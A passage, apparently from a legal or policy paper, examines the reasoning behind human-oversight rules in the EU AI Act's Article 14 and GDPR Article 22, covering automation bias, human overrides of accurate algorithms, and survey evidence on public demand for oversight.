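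The history of Article 22 points to doubt about how well people judge machines, rather than to self-flattery. When the European Commission explained the rule's predecessor in 1992, it warned that a computer's results look objective and that human decision-makers might give them too much weight and abandon their own responsibility. Article 14's warning about automation bias reflects the same doubt.

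But Article 14's list of what overseers must be able to do is one-sided. It includes staying aware that they may rely on the machine too much, but not that they may overrule it when it is right, as most of the judges and hiring managers seem to have done. Perhaps the drafters assumed that a person who pays attention will usually improve the decision. They may also have left out the dangers of human judgment because the law was about the dangers of AI.

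A preference for control is hard to apply to lawmakers, because they don't do the overriding themselves. A member of parliament who votes for Article 14 gives the final decision to a bank employee or a border guard. Lawmakers may want humans as a group to stay in charge, but the experiments on the control premium were about people's own decisions, so they provide little evidence about this broader preference.

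Ordinary people seem to want human oversight even when they don't think humans are more accurate. Sele and Chugunova's participants mostly preferred the model to another person and had more confidence in its predictions. Yet when asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average, and more than 30% chose 100. Sele and Chugunova suggest that people either don't realise oversight can reduce accuracy, or know this and think oversight is worth it.

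Researchers could find out which of these is true of lawmakers by asking them what share of an official's overrides they expect to be correct, then showing them results like those from the bail courts. The results would give lawmakers who had expected most overrides to be correct a reason to reconsider, but not those who want a human to decide for the sake of dignity or who want to be able to stop a system they don't trust.
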